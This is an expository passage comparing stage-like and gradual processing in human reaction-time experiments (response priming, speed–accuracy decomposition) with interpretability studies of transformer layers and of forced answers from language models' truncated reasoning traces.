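The difference between the fingers is puzzling because people didn't know which finger they would need, so their overall preparation when the arrow appeared should have been similar on index-finger and middle-finger trials. But preparation could have affected the two fingers differently. Suppose a right-hand cue first readies the index finger, which also readies the middle finger slightly, and a moment later readies the middle finger fully. Index-finger responses would then be a blend of two states, unprepared and ready, while middle-finger responses would be a blend of three, because that finger could also be partly ready. This would explain why only the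 middle-finger data failed the test, without any continuous change in preparation.

A failed fit to two states therefore doesn't show that preparation is continuous. With a third state, the formula becomes

f_P(t) = p₀f₀(t) + p₁f₁(t) + p₂f₂(t),

where the three proportions add up to 1. If the experimenter never observes the intermediate distribution f₁(t) alone, its shape is largely free. Each extra state adds more freedom, and with enough of them a discrete model can match any smooth distribution. Meyer and colleagues compared several kinds of model and report that discrete models with "two or three states" fitted the simple task best, while a continuous model fitted some of the data from the larger, less natural set of responses better. This comparison is more informative than rejecting two states, but it doesn't rule out a discrete model with more of them.

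### When one gradual process looks like two states

Conversely, a two-state model may fit the data even when preparation is gradual. Suppose that preparation always takes 40 milliseconds but is equally likely to start at any moment between 80 and 280 milliseconds after the cue appears. If the arrow comes at 200 milliseconds, preparation has finished on 40 per cent of trials, hasn't started on another 40 per cent, and is partway through on only 20 per cent.

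If we treat those trials as the in-between state in the earlier table, the five rows would contain 13, 24, 26, 24 and 13 responses per hundred, compared with 15, 25, 20, 25 and 15 for the even blend. With 200 trials, a chi-square test would miss this difference more than half the time, even if we knew the two extreme distributions exactly. A good fit to a blend therefore sets a rough upper limit on how often preparation was partway through. It can't distinguish an instantaneous change from a gradual one that is short compared with the variation in when it starts.

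Van Zandt and Ratcliff made a more general version of this argument in *Statistical mimicking of reaction time data* (1995). Any single process whose speed or starting point varies from trial to trial produces a mixture, because each value has its own distribution of reaction times. An experimenter who sees only the combined distribution may be unable to tell what kind of process produced it. Van Zandt and Ratcliff recommended testing specific models and using other measures alongside reaction time.

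In the priming experiments, a rival model must fit more than one distribution of reaction times. It must produce the right times with no cue and after a long cue, and its times after a medium cue must look like a blend of the two. A gradual process can do this if its timing varies enough, as in the example above, but not if it leaves people about half-prepared on most trials. The simple task is therefore good evidence that people were seldom halfway prepared when the arrow appeared, but weaker evidence that no halfway state exists.

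### Separating guesses from finished answers

Preparation is only one of the processes between a stimulus and a response. Meyer, Irwin and colleagues (1988) introduced speed–accuracy decomposition in *The Dynamics of Cognition and Action* to study how people evaluate the stimulus. The method estimates how much partial information someone has before they finish evaluating it.

The method combines two kinds of trial. On ordinary trials, people see a stimulus and respond as soon as they are nearly certain of the answer. On signal trials, a tone sounds shortly after the stimulus, and anyone who hasn't responded yet must guess at once. The trials come in random order and begin identically, so people can't change strategy when a tone is coming.

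Researchers interrupt a language model in much the same way when they cut off its reasoning to force an answer. But people sometimes finish ordinary processing just in time, so some of their responses on signal trials aren't guesses. Average accuracy on those trials therefore mixes finished answers with unfinished ones.

Mixing finished and unfinished trials can produce the averaging artefact. When the tone sounds later, people have finished on more trials, so average accuracy rises even if they know nothing about the answer on the trials they haven't finished.

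The method removes the finished answers by treating each signal trial as a race. Ordinary processing starts with the stimulus and guessing starts with the tone, and whichever finishes first produces the response. If the two finishing times are independent, the probability that a signal trial is still unanswered at time C is the probability that ordinary processing hasn't finished multiplied by the probability that guessing hasn't. The ordinary trials show how often ordinary processing finishes by time C, so we can solve for the guesses:

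P(guess finished by C) = [P(signal trial answered by C) − P(ordinary trial answered by C)] / [1 − P(ordinary trial answered by C)].

For example, if people have answered 30 per cent of ordinary trials and 86 per cent of signal trials by 500 milliseconds, the probability that guessing has finished is (0.86 − 0.30)/0.70, or 80 per cent.

A second equation recovers the accuracy of the guesses. Let w be the probability that ordinary processing wins the race, which the researcher can calculate from the ordinary reaction times and the guessing times just estimated. Let a be the accuracy of ordinary processing when it wins. Correct responses on signal trials come from one of the two sources, so

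signal-trial accuracy = wa + (1 − w) × guessing accuracy,

and therefore

guessing accuracy = (signal-trial accuracy − wa) / (1 − w).

If people are right on 80 per cent of signal trials, and ordinary processing wins 40 per cent of the races with 95 per cent accuracy, then (0.80 − 0.40 × 0.95)/0.60, or 70 per cent, of the guesses must be correct.

If evaluation supplies nothing until it is finished, guessing accuracy should stay at 50 per cent however late the tone comes. If it supplies one partial result, guesses should improve with later tones and then level off. If information accumulates continuously, guesses should improve steadily.

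### One letter string or two

In one experiment, people decided whether a single string of letters was a word, such as MAID, or a nonword, such as BROP. The tones came at six average delays, from 100 to 275 milliseconds after the string appeared. As the delay increased, guessing accuracy rose steadily to nearly 85 per cent, without levelling off. On ordinary trials, people were about 95 per cent correct.

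In another experiment, people saw two letter strings and responded "same" if both were words (MAID and ROCK) or both were nonwords (BROP and MISK), and "different" if only one was a word (COAT and WASK). Guesses after the earliest tone were only about 53 per cent correct, even though the fastest ordinary responses came at nearly the same time and were highly accurate. After later tones, guessing accuracy levelled off near 68 per cent, well below the 93 per cent on ordinary trials.

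Meyer and colleagues interpret the first result as evidence of gradual accumulation and the second as evidence of a discrete process that produces at least one partial result before it finishes. They suggest that comparing two strings encouraged discrete processing because each string is either a word or not, and the two either match or don't. In a separate experiment, people judged whether sentences were true, and their guesses again improved steadily.

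If the race model is correct, the steady rise for single strings rules out an all-or-none process, because guesses under such a process would have stayed at chance. The rise is weaker evidence against a process with an intermediate step, because the equations remove the finished trials but still average over unfinished ones that may have reached different points. If partial information arrives all at once, but at a different time on each trial, this averaging can still produce a smooth rise.

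The second experiment's evidence for a step is incomplete. The tones came at average delays of 150, 425, 475, 525 and 575 milliseconds, so the experiment didn't sample the long interval between the first two delays, when guesses improved. The results are better evidence that the accuracy of guesses stayed level for a time than that it rose suddenly.

The 68 per cent accuracy on unfinished trials is also ambiguous. Each of these trials might have supplied the same weak information, or people might have known the answer for certain on 36 per cent of them and guessed blindly on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.50 = 0.68. Each trial provides only one guess, so accuracy alone can't separate these possibilities.

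### A plateau without a step

Ratcliff argued in 1988 that a diffusion model can also produce an apparent plateau. Trials with strong evidence for the right answer tend to reach a threshold early, and guesses come from the trials that remain. Evidence keeps accumulating on those trials, but more of them drop out as they reach the threshold, so the average quality of the evidence among the rest eventually stops improving.

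We can calculate where guessing accuracy would level off in the basic drift-diffusion model, if people guess whichever answer the evidence currently favours. The limit is

(e^m − 2m/π) / (e^m + e^(−m)), where m = Av/s².

A, v and s are again the threshold, the drift and the size of the noise. By the model's error formula, the 93 per cent accuracy on ordinary trials with pairs implies m ≈ 1.29, which gives a limit of 72 per cent. This is close to the 68 per cent that Meyer and colleagues estimated, even though the model has no intermediate step.

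For single strings, where ordinary accuracy was 95 per cent, the same formula limits the accuracy of guesses to 75 per cent, but the observed accuracy reached nearly 85 per cent. So this version of the model can roughly reproduce the plateau that seemed to favour discrete processing, but not the full rise that seemed to favour continuous processing. Versions in which the drift varies from trial to trial have more freedom to fit both.

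Meyer and colleagues accept that a diffusion model can produce an apparent plateau, though they say other aspects of their results may count against this explanation. Both sides agree that guesses levelled off, but they disagree about whether this happened because the evaluation paused or because the mix of unfinished trials changed.

### Is the race independent?

Both equations assume that the tone doesn't affect ordinary processing. In *Partial information or facilitation?* (1991), Ritske de Jong raised the possibility that people hurry when they hear the tone and finish some evaluations sooner.

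Suppose, for example, that people have no partial information, so their guesses are 50 per cent correct. At their ordinary speed, 40 per cent of evaluations would win the race, but the tone speeds them up so that 60 per cent do. Finished answers are 95 per cent correct, so accuracy on signal trials is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 77 per cent. A researcher who assumes that only 40 per cent finished would calculate a guessing accuracy of (0.77 − 0.40 × 0.95)/0.60, or 65 per cent, and wrongly conclude that people had partial information.

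Some evidence favours the race model. When the tone came later, the estimated distribution of guessing times moved later too but kept roughly the same shape, as we would expect if guessing is a separate process that starts with the tone. For single strings, guesses usually took less than about 200 milliseconds after the tone, whatever the tone's delay. But this regularity doesn't directly test whether the tone also speeds up evaluation.

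In *The Robustness and Applicability of Speed-Accuracy Decomposition*, Smith, Kounios and Osterhout generated artificial data with known properties and checked whether the method could recover those properties. The method was reasonably robust to certain violations of its assumptions. Because the size of the error depends on the details of the experiment, they recommend that researchers using it run simulations based on their own results. In the example above, the error is large because the tone changes the outcome of one race in five.

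### Different tasks and different processes

Whether processing looked all-or-none or gradual depended on the mental process and the task. Response preparation looked all-or-none when there were two simple responses, but with four it didn't look that way for every finger. Evaluating one letter string looked gradual, while evaluating two looked stepwise. Later work with the priming method found that activation spreading between related concepts in memory isn't all-or-none.

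The simple priming task and the single-string task, which both required people to tell words from nonwords, suggest how discrete and continuous processing might fit together. Evaluation seemed to build up gradually, but preparation based on the same judgement seemed to be all-or-none. Both could be true if people accumulate evidence about the string gradually but don't start preparing a finger to respond until that evidence reaches a criterion. In Miller's terms, the transformation would be continuous and the transmission discrete.

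But the guesses show that people can use an unfinished evaluation when a tone forces them to respond. Partial information may therefore be available to the response system without normally being sent there. People also had different reasons to use it in the two experiments. Wrong guesses were expected after a tone, while preparing the wrong finger before an arrow would have slowed the next response. To test whether this explains the different results, researchers could use both methods with the same people and the same words, and vary the penalty for preparing the wrong finger.

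## Stages and gradual refinement across a model's layers

The design of a language model settles some questions that psychologists could approach only through reaction times. Most current models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it. If hₗ is a token's hidden state on entering layer *l*, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of the two parts, then

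hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ.

Whatever an early layer adds therefore stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it.

The layers run in order for each token, but attention at layer 10 uses the hidden states that earlier tokens had when they entered layer 10, so a later token can use unfinished results. If the model works something out for an earlier token only at layer 40, a later token can use it from layer 41 onwards. The lower layers can use it only if the model writes it in the text.

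### Miller's three senses in a transformer

In Miller's terms, the hidden state is a graded code and a written token is a discrete one. The model's design doesn't determine whether later layers treat the hidden state as graded or discrete. If researchers gradually shift a hidden state that represents Russia towards Japan, the shifts might have no effect until the answer flips from Moscow to Tokyo, or each shift might slightly change the probability of each answer.

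The transformation is discrete at the level of layers, since there is no state halfway between layer 10 and layer 11. But an operation such as recalling a capital city might happen in a single layer or build up over ten.

Transmission between layers is discrete too, because each layer passes on its whole output at once. But if recalling the capital takes ten layers, only experiments can show whether the next operation starts using the unfinished result after one of those layers or uses it only once it is complete.

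### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, made the first full case for stages by depth. They either deleted one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers in eight older open models with 12 to 48 layers, without retraining. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two layers was nearly as bad in some. Both changes did little damage in the middle layers, and swaps did less damage than deletions.

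Neighbouring layers also formed blocks with similar hidden states. Lad and colleagues combined these results with internal measurements from a wider set of models and proposed four stages.

| Proposed stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join fragments into words and names | Attention concentrates on the nearest tokens |
| Feature engineering | Work out meanings in context | Probes for word meaning are most accurate near the middle |
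| Prediction ensembling | Turn meanings into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common from the middle onwards |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common near the end |

The probes classified whether a word such as "bank" had the same meaning in two sentences. They performed best at a depth where the model's prediction of the next token was still very uncertain, so the meaning was available before the prediction narrowed. We would expect this order from either stages or a cascade, in which each level lags behind the one that feeds it. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between their stages are approximate and that several stages may occur within a single layer. Operations that overlap in this way don't meet Sternberg's definition of stages.

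Researchers also disagree on how many stages there are. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) proposes three, for forming concepts, reasoning and producing text, and splits the reasoning layers into active and idle ones. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) also finds three, but defines them by how similar the hidden states of neighbouring layers are, and ends the first phase a quarter of the way through each model. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used random embeddings, so the geometry alone doesn't explain it. But researchers can divide a gradual curve at a round fraction even if nothing changes suddenly there.

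### Reading a provisional prediction at every layer

The case for gradual refinement relies on methods that show what the model would predict if it stopped early. The best known is the logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the hidden state from a middle layer and applies the step that normally follows the last layer:

provisional prediction = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)).

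Here norm rescales the hidden state, W turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tuned lens, from 2023, first replaces the hidden state hₗ with Aₗhₗ + bₗ, where Aₗ is a matrix and bₗ is a vector. Researchers train Aₗ and bₗ separately for each layer to bring that layer's provisional prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

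*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the tuned lens to four open models and describes their predictions as "guess-then-refine". After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with about a third of the time after the last layer. The first layer has almost no information about the context, so a common word such as "the" is the best guess. Later layers changed about 80 per cent of the early common-word guesses.

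On multiple-choice questions, the permitted answers A, B, C and D rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the model, and the model chose among them in the second half. Gupta and colleagues checked this without the lens. They copied the hidden state at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when the state was copied into an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when the state was copied into a layer beyond a transition near the middle.

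This test shows roughly when the answer position has received the necessary information from the question. It doesn't show that the model finishes collecting the options before it starts choosing, because a weak preference for B could form while all four letters are still rising.

### Refinement in the second half

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured what each layer contributes, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B working on maths problems. Apart from the last few, layers in the second half changed the hidden state much less than those in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half still affected the prediction but had little effect on what the layers after it added. The late layers therefore seem to adjust the prediction without building on one another.

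The researchers then skipped layers only for earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top. The logit lens showed predictions starting to converge on the final one about halfway through the model too. This is evidence of gradual refinement, but only in the second half, and it begins at a fairly sharp boundary. The first half produces results that later tokens can use, while the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token.

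Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps between the hidden states of a small Qwen model and those of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model spread the same computation over more, smaller steps. This counts against the idea that each extra layer adds a new stage, but a stage made up of several layers could also spread over more layers in a larger model.

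Csordás and colleagues found no sign that harder problems used later layers. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result with short stories about families. A model had to combine two to ten relationships to say how two people were related. In some of the larger models, correct answers to easy stories became readable several layers earlier than answers to hard ones. The results may differ because Curth and colleagues looked at a single token that contained the whole answer, while Csordás and colleagues averaged over longer answers in which many tokens may have been easy to predict.

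### Many layers making similar corrections

Small updates don't have to follow a smooth path. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose that most middle layers make similar corrections, each with its own error, and that adding these corrections together averages the errors out.

If the errors are independent, the error of the average of ℓ layers shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should shrink as 1/ℓ. Under smooth refinement it should shrink much faster, typically as 1/ℓ³ once training has converged. Both predictions held in small test networks. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 published results for language models and estimated an exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3. With that exponent, doubling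 the number of layers divides this part of the loss by about 2.3, compared with 8 under smooth refinement.

The directions of the updates also fit averaging. Successive steps on a smooth path point in similar directions, but updates from neighbouring layers in the models had only weakly related directions. The scaling result is less decisive, because smooth refinement also produced an exponent near 1 in test networks that hadn't finished training, and Liu and colleagues can't rule out other mechanisms.

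Averaging is also compatible with stages that each span many layers. Liu and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a model completes a sentence about where the Space Needle is. One group of layers seemed to retrieve information about the building, and a later group seemed to extract "Seattle". Averaging could happen within each group.

Networks with only as many layers as the task needs may behave differently. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, so the ideal intermediate results were known. When the number of layers matched the number of levels in the grammar, a linear readout could recover the ideal prediction for each level after the corresponding layer. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* also found that models use their depth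 more effectively if training starts with few layers and gradually adds more in the middle. The transformer design therefore does not force later layers to contribute little.

### Does tolerance of swaps count against stages?

Suppose layer f comes before layer g. The hidden state after both is

h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)).

With the order reversed, it is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

The two results are equal if each layer adds the same thing whether or not the other has already run. For example, if f always adds 3 and g always adds 5, the total rises by 8 in either order. But if g doubles the total instead, a starting total of 1 becomes 8 if f runs first and 5 if g runs first.

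Tolerance of swaps therefore suggests that neither layer depends on the other's result. This reverses the logic of the additive-factors method, in which delays that add may mean that two operations take place one after the other. Layers whose outputs simply add could have run at the same time. So the swapping results are evidence against treating each middle layer as a separate stage, but not against larger stages, because neighbouring layers within one stage might well be interchangeable.

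A model's tolerance of layer deletion is harder to interpret, because later layers may compensate for the missing one. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing middle layers disturbed the updates of later layers more than removing outer layers did. A model can therefore keep its answer while much of the processing behind it changes. Csordás and colleagues also note that in all the studies they cite, models are generally robust to deletion except on mathematical tasks, as we would expect if those tasks depend more on intermediate results.

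*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested two senses in which a model's layers might be interchangeable. It either swapped the positions of two layers, so that both still ran, or replaced one with a copy of the other, so that the replaced layer's computation was lost. Replacement changed the predictions at least as much as swapping in every case tested, and the gap grew during the training of two Pythia models. This suggests that training leads layers to perform different computations, whose order matters relatively little.

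Garcia's results also weaken the evidence from blocks of similar hidden states, because they suggest that layers with similar hidden states may do different work. Removing a layer from Qwen3-8B raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 9.6 per cent when the layer was chosen by the similarity of hidden states and by 2.5 per cent when it was chosen by the swap test.

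Repeating or skipping whole blocks of layers is a better test of larger stages. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) did this for every run of consecutive layers in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy collapsed for blocks that spanned layer 6, while repeating layers 18 to 22 slightly improved it. The similarity of hidden states also changed sharply at layer 6, which suggests a stage boundary there, although the accuracy drop alone could come from disrupting a fragile early layer.

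*CircuitProbe* (2026) reports even more precise boundaries. Repeating certain blocks of three to five layers improved reasoning, and shifting the block by a single layer removed the gain. But a 40-layer model has about 110 such blocks. The highest of 110 noisy scores is usually partly luck, so the neighbouring blocks would tend to score lower even without a real boundary. To rule this out, researchers would have to choose the block on one set of questions and compare it with its neighbours on another.

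### Boundaries for single tokens

Different tokens pass through the supposed stages at different depths. In the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, words such as "the" first became the top prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. A boundary at layer 12 would therefore come after the prediction has formed for some tokens and before it has for others. Averaging over tokens could also turn sudden changes at different layers into a smooth curve. *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) likewise treats early, middle and late stages as rough descriptions of a process that is less synchronised than averages suggest.

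Some of the gradual change also appears in single tokens. Liu and colleagues plotted the size of each update for each token in a 24-layer Pythia model. For 99.6 per cent of tokens, the middle layers all changed the hidden state by similar small amounts. The exceptions, which hardly changed in the middle layers, were usually the first tokens of documents. This rules out one large jump in the middle of the network as the usual pattern, but it doesn't rule out a change of function, because updates of equal size can have different effects.

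Other results suggest sharp changes on single inputs. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a model that answers "Moscow" to a prompt about Russia. The researchers replaced the hidden state at the word "Russia" with the corresponding one from a prompt about Japan. Doing this at any layer up to 21 changed the answer to "Tokyo", but from layer 22 onwards the answer stayed "Moscow". By then, the relevant information had already passed from that word to later tokens.

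The switch may look sharper than it was, because the test recorded only the winning answer. Even if information about Russia had reached later tokens gradually, the answer would still have flipped at one layer, when "Moscow" overtook "Tokyo". In similar experiments, Curth and colleagues used a graded score, from 0 if copying had no effect to 1 if it fully restored the original preference between two answers. That score could show a partial transfer on a single prompt, but their main results average it over up to 30 stories. Plotting the score by layer for individual stories would be a better test of whether the transfer is sudden.

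### How the readout shapes the curve

A lens can make a gradual change look sudden. In an invented example, the correct token's score rises by one point per layer relative to its only rival's.

| Layer | Lead of the correct token's score | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | 2% |
| 12 | −2 | 12% |
| 14 | 0 | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 88% |
| 18 | 4 | 98% |

The score rises at a constant rate, but most of the increase in probability comes between layers 12 and 16. Researchers should therefore plot the scores as well as the probabilities before calling a steep rise in probability a transition.

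The logit lens can also create a step because it assumes that a middle layer uses the same format as the last one. If the model computes an answer early and converts it to the output format later, the lens will show only the conversion. Curth and colleagues found that words for family relations suddenly became readable about two-thirds of the way through every model. The answer could form at that point, or it could form earlier and only become readable there.

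The tuned lens corrects for differences in format, but it has a different bias because it is trained to predict the final output. It may reveal what later layers are likely to do with a hidden state instead of how far the model has got. It could also favour common tokens because they appear most often in training. Gupta and colleagues tested for this by training one version on the most common token a thousand times less often. That token still dominated the early predictions, so this bias probably didn't produce the early guesses.

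A model doesn't always output the answer that a lens finds in its layers. On the longest family stories, the logit lens found the correct answer in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning up to 50 per cent of the time, but the model's final accuracy was only 10 per cent. Its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in, perhaps because the researchers hadn't used the prompt format it was trained on. In nearly all the models, the probability of family words also fell in the last few layers and the predictions became more spread out. At least for this task, this is the opposite of what "residual sharpening" would lead us to expect.

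A newer method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to a hidden state would affect the output. It averages this effect over many tokens, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that the average need not behave like any individual case. In one example from *MicroLens*, the model had to give the opposite of "undue". Using the lens to swap "undue" for "rural" inside the model changed the answer to "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, neither word was detectable with the lens, and the swap failed. But in the Russia example, copying the whole hidden state worked at every layer up to 21, so information about a word can affect the answer well before the word is detectable with the lens. The layer at which a word first appears in a readout like this may therefore depend more on the lens than on when the model begins to process the word.

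## Does a reasoning model's answer arrive suddenly or build up?

Researchers can track how an answer develops by stopping a model partway through its reasoning trace and making it respond. Experiments of this kind from 2026 have produced conflicting results. In some, the model goes from uncertainty to near-certainty within one sentence, often long before the trace ends. In others, the answer builds up over many steps or becomes stable only near the end. Much of the conflict arises because the researchers measured different things on different kinds of traces.

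### Forced answers and rollouts

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete reasoning trace, then forced it to answer from the trace cut off after each sentence in turn. To force an answer, they added the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the final answer is". They also did this once with no reasoning at all. For each forced answer, they recorded the answer and the model's confidence, defined as the probability of the most likely first token.

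Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, cut a model's reasoning trace at each paragraph break, sampled 50 continuations (rollouts) from there, and counted how many ended in a given answer. They measured a step's effect as the share of rollouts ending in that answer after the step minus the share before it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and checked again, which left the share unchanged. In a later, similar-looking step, the model found a sign error in the position of one point, which raised the share from about 52 per cent to about 94.

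A forced answer depends on what the model can produce now, while a rollout also includes the reasoning it would have done next. Suppose a model reliably multiplies 347 by 86 when it can write out the steps. Before it writes anything, its forced answer may almost always be wrong, yet nearly every rollout will end in 29,842. The forced answer becomes correct only around the final addition, while the share of rollouts that reach the right answer hardly changes. Du and colleagues make the same point about a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly, where no step changes the share even though each may be necessary.

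The forced answer is therefore closer to what psychologists mean by partial information. The rollout share measures how predictable the outcome is, and an outcome can be predictable long before the answer is available.

### Where the comparison with interrupted people fails

Cutting off a model's reasoning trace to force an answer resembles the signal trials of speed–accuracy decomposition, in which a tone tells people to respond at once. Unlike a psychologist running those trials, a researcher who cuts a trace knows that the reasoning was unfinished, and can cut the same trace after every sentence to get the probability of an answer at each point.

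The comparison fails in other ways. A person in such an experiment expects the tone and has practised responding to it. A model normally receives the end-of-reasoning marker only after a finished trace, so a trace that stops in the middle of a calculation is unusual input. The model may show low confidence because it handles the interruption badly, even if it has useful partial information. Scalena and colleagues also acknowledge that the added words push the model to commit to an answer it might have reconsidered.

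Processing also continues after the trace is cut, because the model runs all its layers on the added words and every token of the answer. It may therefore complete a short calculation while answering. De Jong pointed out that the tone in a human experiment may cause a similar problem.

The model can also copy its forced answer from the unfinished text. If the last sentence before the cut is "so the base has area 12", the model may answer 12 even though the problem asks for a volume. That answer would reflect the most recent result in the text and reveal little about the state of the final answer.

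### One large jump in confidence

Scalena and colleagues tested three models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The problems were competition maths (MATH-500), harder competition maths (AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest (median over 3,119 traces, 95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 4.9). Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. Every trace has one, even if confidence rises gradually with some noise, so finding a boundary is not evidence of a sudden change. The ratio is better evidence, because if a trace contained 30 rises with sizes drawn at random from an exponential distribution, the largest would typically be only about 1.2 times the second largest.

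The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma usually reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, depending on the problem set, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. From then on, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values.

Judging by the published counts for gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, about 41 per cent of traces passed through at least one confident forced answer before the boundary that differed from the final one. These traces averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for the others. Separate traces for the same problem also tended to pass through the same intermediate answers. This looks more like a series of distinct results than a slow accumulation of evidence for one answer, although some of the intermediate answers may be numbers the model copied from its working.

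Scalena and colleagues left out several kinds of traces:

- traces in which the model already answered correctly without reasoning
- traces in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5
- traces in which a different forced answer began with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can, because the confidence measure could then confuse them

The first two exclusions leave only cases with a substantial rise in confidence. That rise could still be gradual, such as a climb of 0.5 over 50 sentences in steps of 0.01. But because the exclusions remove cases in which reasoning made little or no difference, we can't use the results to estimate how often a model's answers arrive suddenly in general.

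The confidence measure can also miss an abrupt change of answer, because it tracks confidence in whichever answer is currently ahead. If the forced answer changes from 12 to 15, each with 90 per cent confidence, the measure stays at 90 per cent.

### Corrupting the numbers before and after the jump

To test whether the text before the boundary matters more than the text after it, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. They picked a fixed percentage of the numbers at random and raised or lowered each by 1 to 5, then checked whether the forced answer still matched the original.

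| Share of numbers changed | Original answer kept, changes before the boundary | Original answer kept, changes after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the changes. When the researchers corrupted the earlier text, they also cut the trace at the boundary, so the model had no later text to recover from. When they corrupted the later text, they kept the whole trace, including an intact copy of the reasoning that had led to the answer. A fairer test would also corrupt the earlier numbers and keep the rest of the trace. The model might then give its original answer more often, because the later text usually repeats it.

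Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. The cuts show that the model can usually reach its answer without this text. But changing half of the numbers in the text altered the answer in 28 per cent of runs, so the model still uses the text when it is there. A later check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if it had found one.

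### Answers that hardly change at all

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to give an answer after each sentence of their reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions, solved maths problems with numerical answers, wrote search queries and chose software tools. Averaged over all the datasets, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed on only 32 per cent of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

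If the forced answer is the same before the first sentence and after the last, either the answer was available before the reasoning began or the model made a lucky guess, which would happen a quarter of the time on a question with four options. Neither is evidence that the answer arrived suddenly during the trace. Scalena and colleagues excluded such traces when the answer was correct, which is one reason the two studies give such different impressions of how much reasoning matters.

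The average also hides large differences between tasks. The choice of tool almost never changed, but about half of the multiple-choice answers changed at least once, even after Datta and colleagues smoothed out brief flips. There were about three of these flips per trace on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so how often an answer changes depends on whether we count answers that last only a sentence or two.

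A model's answer may also stay the same while its probability rises gradually. For example, option B may lead throughout as its probability rises from 30 to 99 per cent and the other options share the rest. The rise would appear in a record of B's probability but not in a record of the leading option.

### Gradual climbs to wrong answers

Du and colleagues sorted traces by how the rollout share changed. They called a share high if they could be confident it was above one half, which with 50 rollouts means at least 32. A trace climbs if it starts below this level and ends above it. The climb is sudden if a single step covers at least half the distance between the trace's lowest and highest shares, and gradual otherwise.

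They tested Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems and grade-school maths in thinking mode, where it writes a long trace before responding. They also tested it and two larger Qwen3 models with thinking mode off, where the model works through the problem in its response. For responses that ended in a wrong answer, the table shows how the share of rollouts ending in that same answer changed.

| How the model reached a wrong answer | Thinking mode on | Thinking mode off, three models |
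|---|---|---|
| Gradual climb | 59% | 39–46% |
| Sudden climb | 24% | 48–56% |
| High from the first step to the last | 12% | 1–3% |

The thinking model's wrong answers therefore usually built up over several steps. With thinking mode off, steps that stated the final answer were the type most likely to shift the share in a wrong response, which helps explain why sudden climbs were more common.

These figures don't describe correct answers. Du and colleagues tracked the chance of a correct answer over all of the thinking model's responses, and in 61 per cent of them it was high at every step. For most problems, then, the model was likely to succeed from the beginning, so the rollouts showed no rise in that chance.

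The "gradual" category also includes climbs made up of abrupt jumps, such as a share that goes from 10 per cent to 40, then 70, then 100. Du and colleagues looked for smoother rises, made up of several small increases in a row, and found signs of them in 13 per cent of the thinking traces. That figure includes traces with correct answers, so we can't use it to work out how many of the gradual climbs to wrong answers were smooth.

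Their method for identifying important steps could also mistake a gradual rise for a sudden jump, because it assumes that the share stays flat between jumps. In simulated traces that rose steadily over five steps, it attributed the rise to a single step 81 per cent of the time. Genkin and colleagues' analysis of neurons carried a similar risk. The six-pattern classification doesn't assume flat segments, so this problem doesn't affect the 59 per cent figure.

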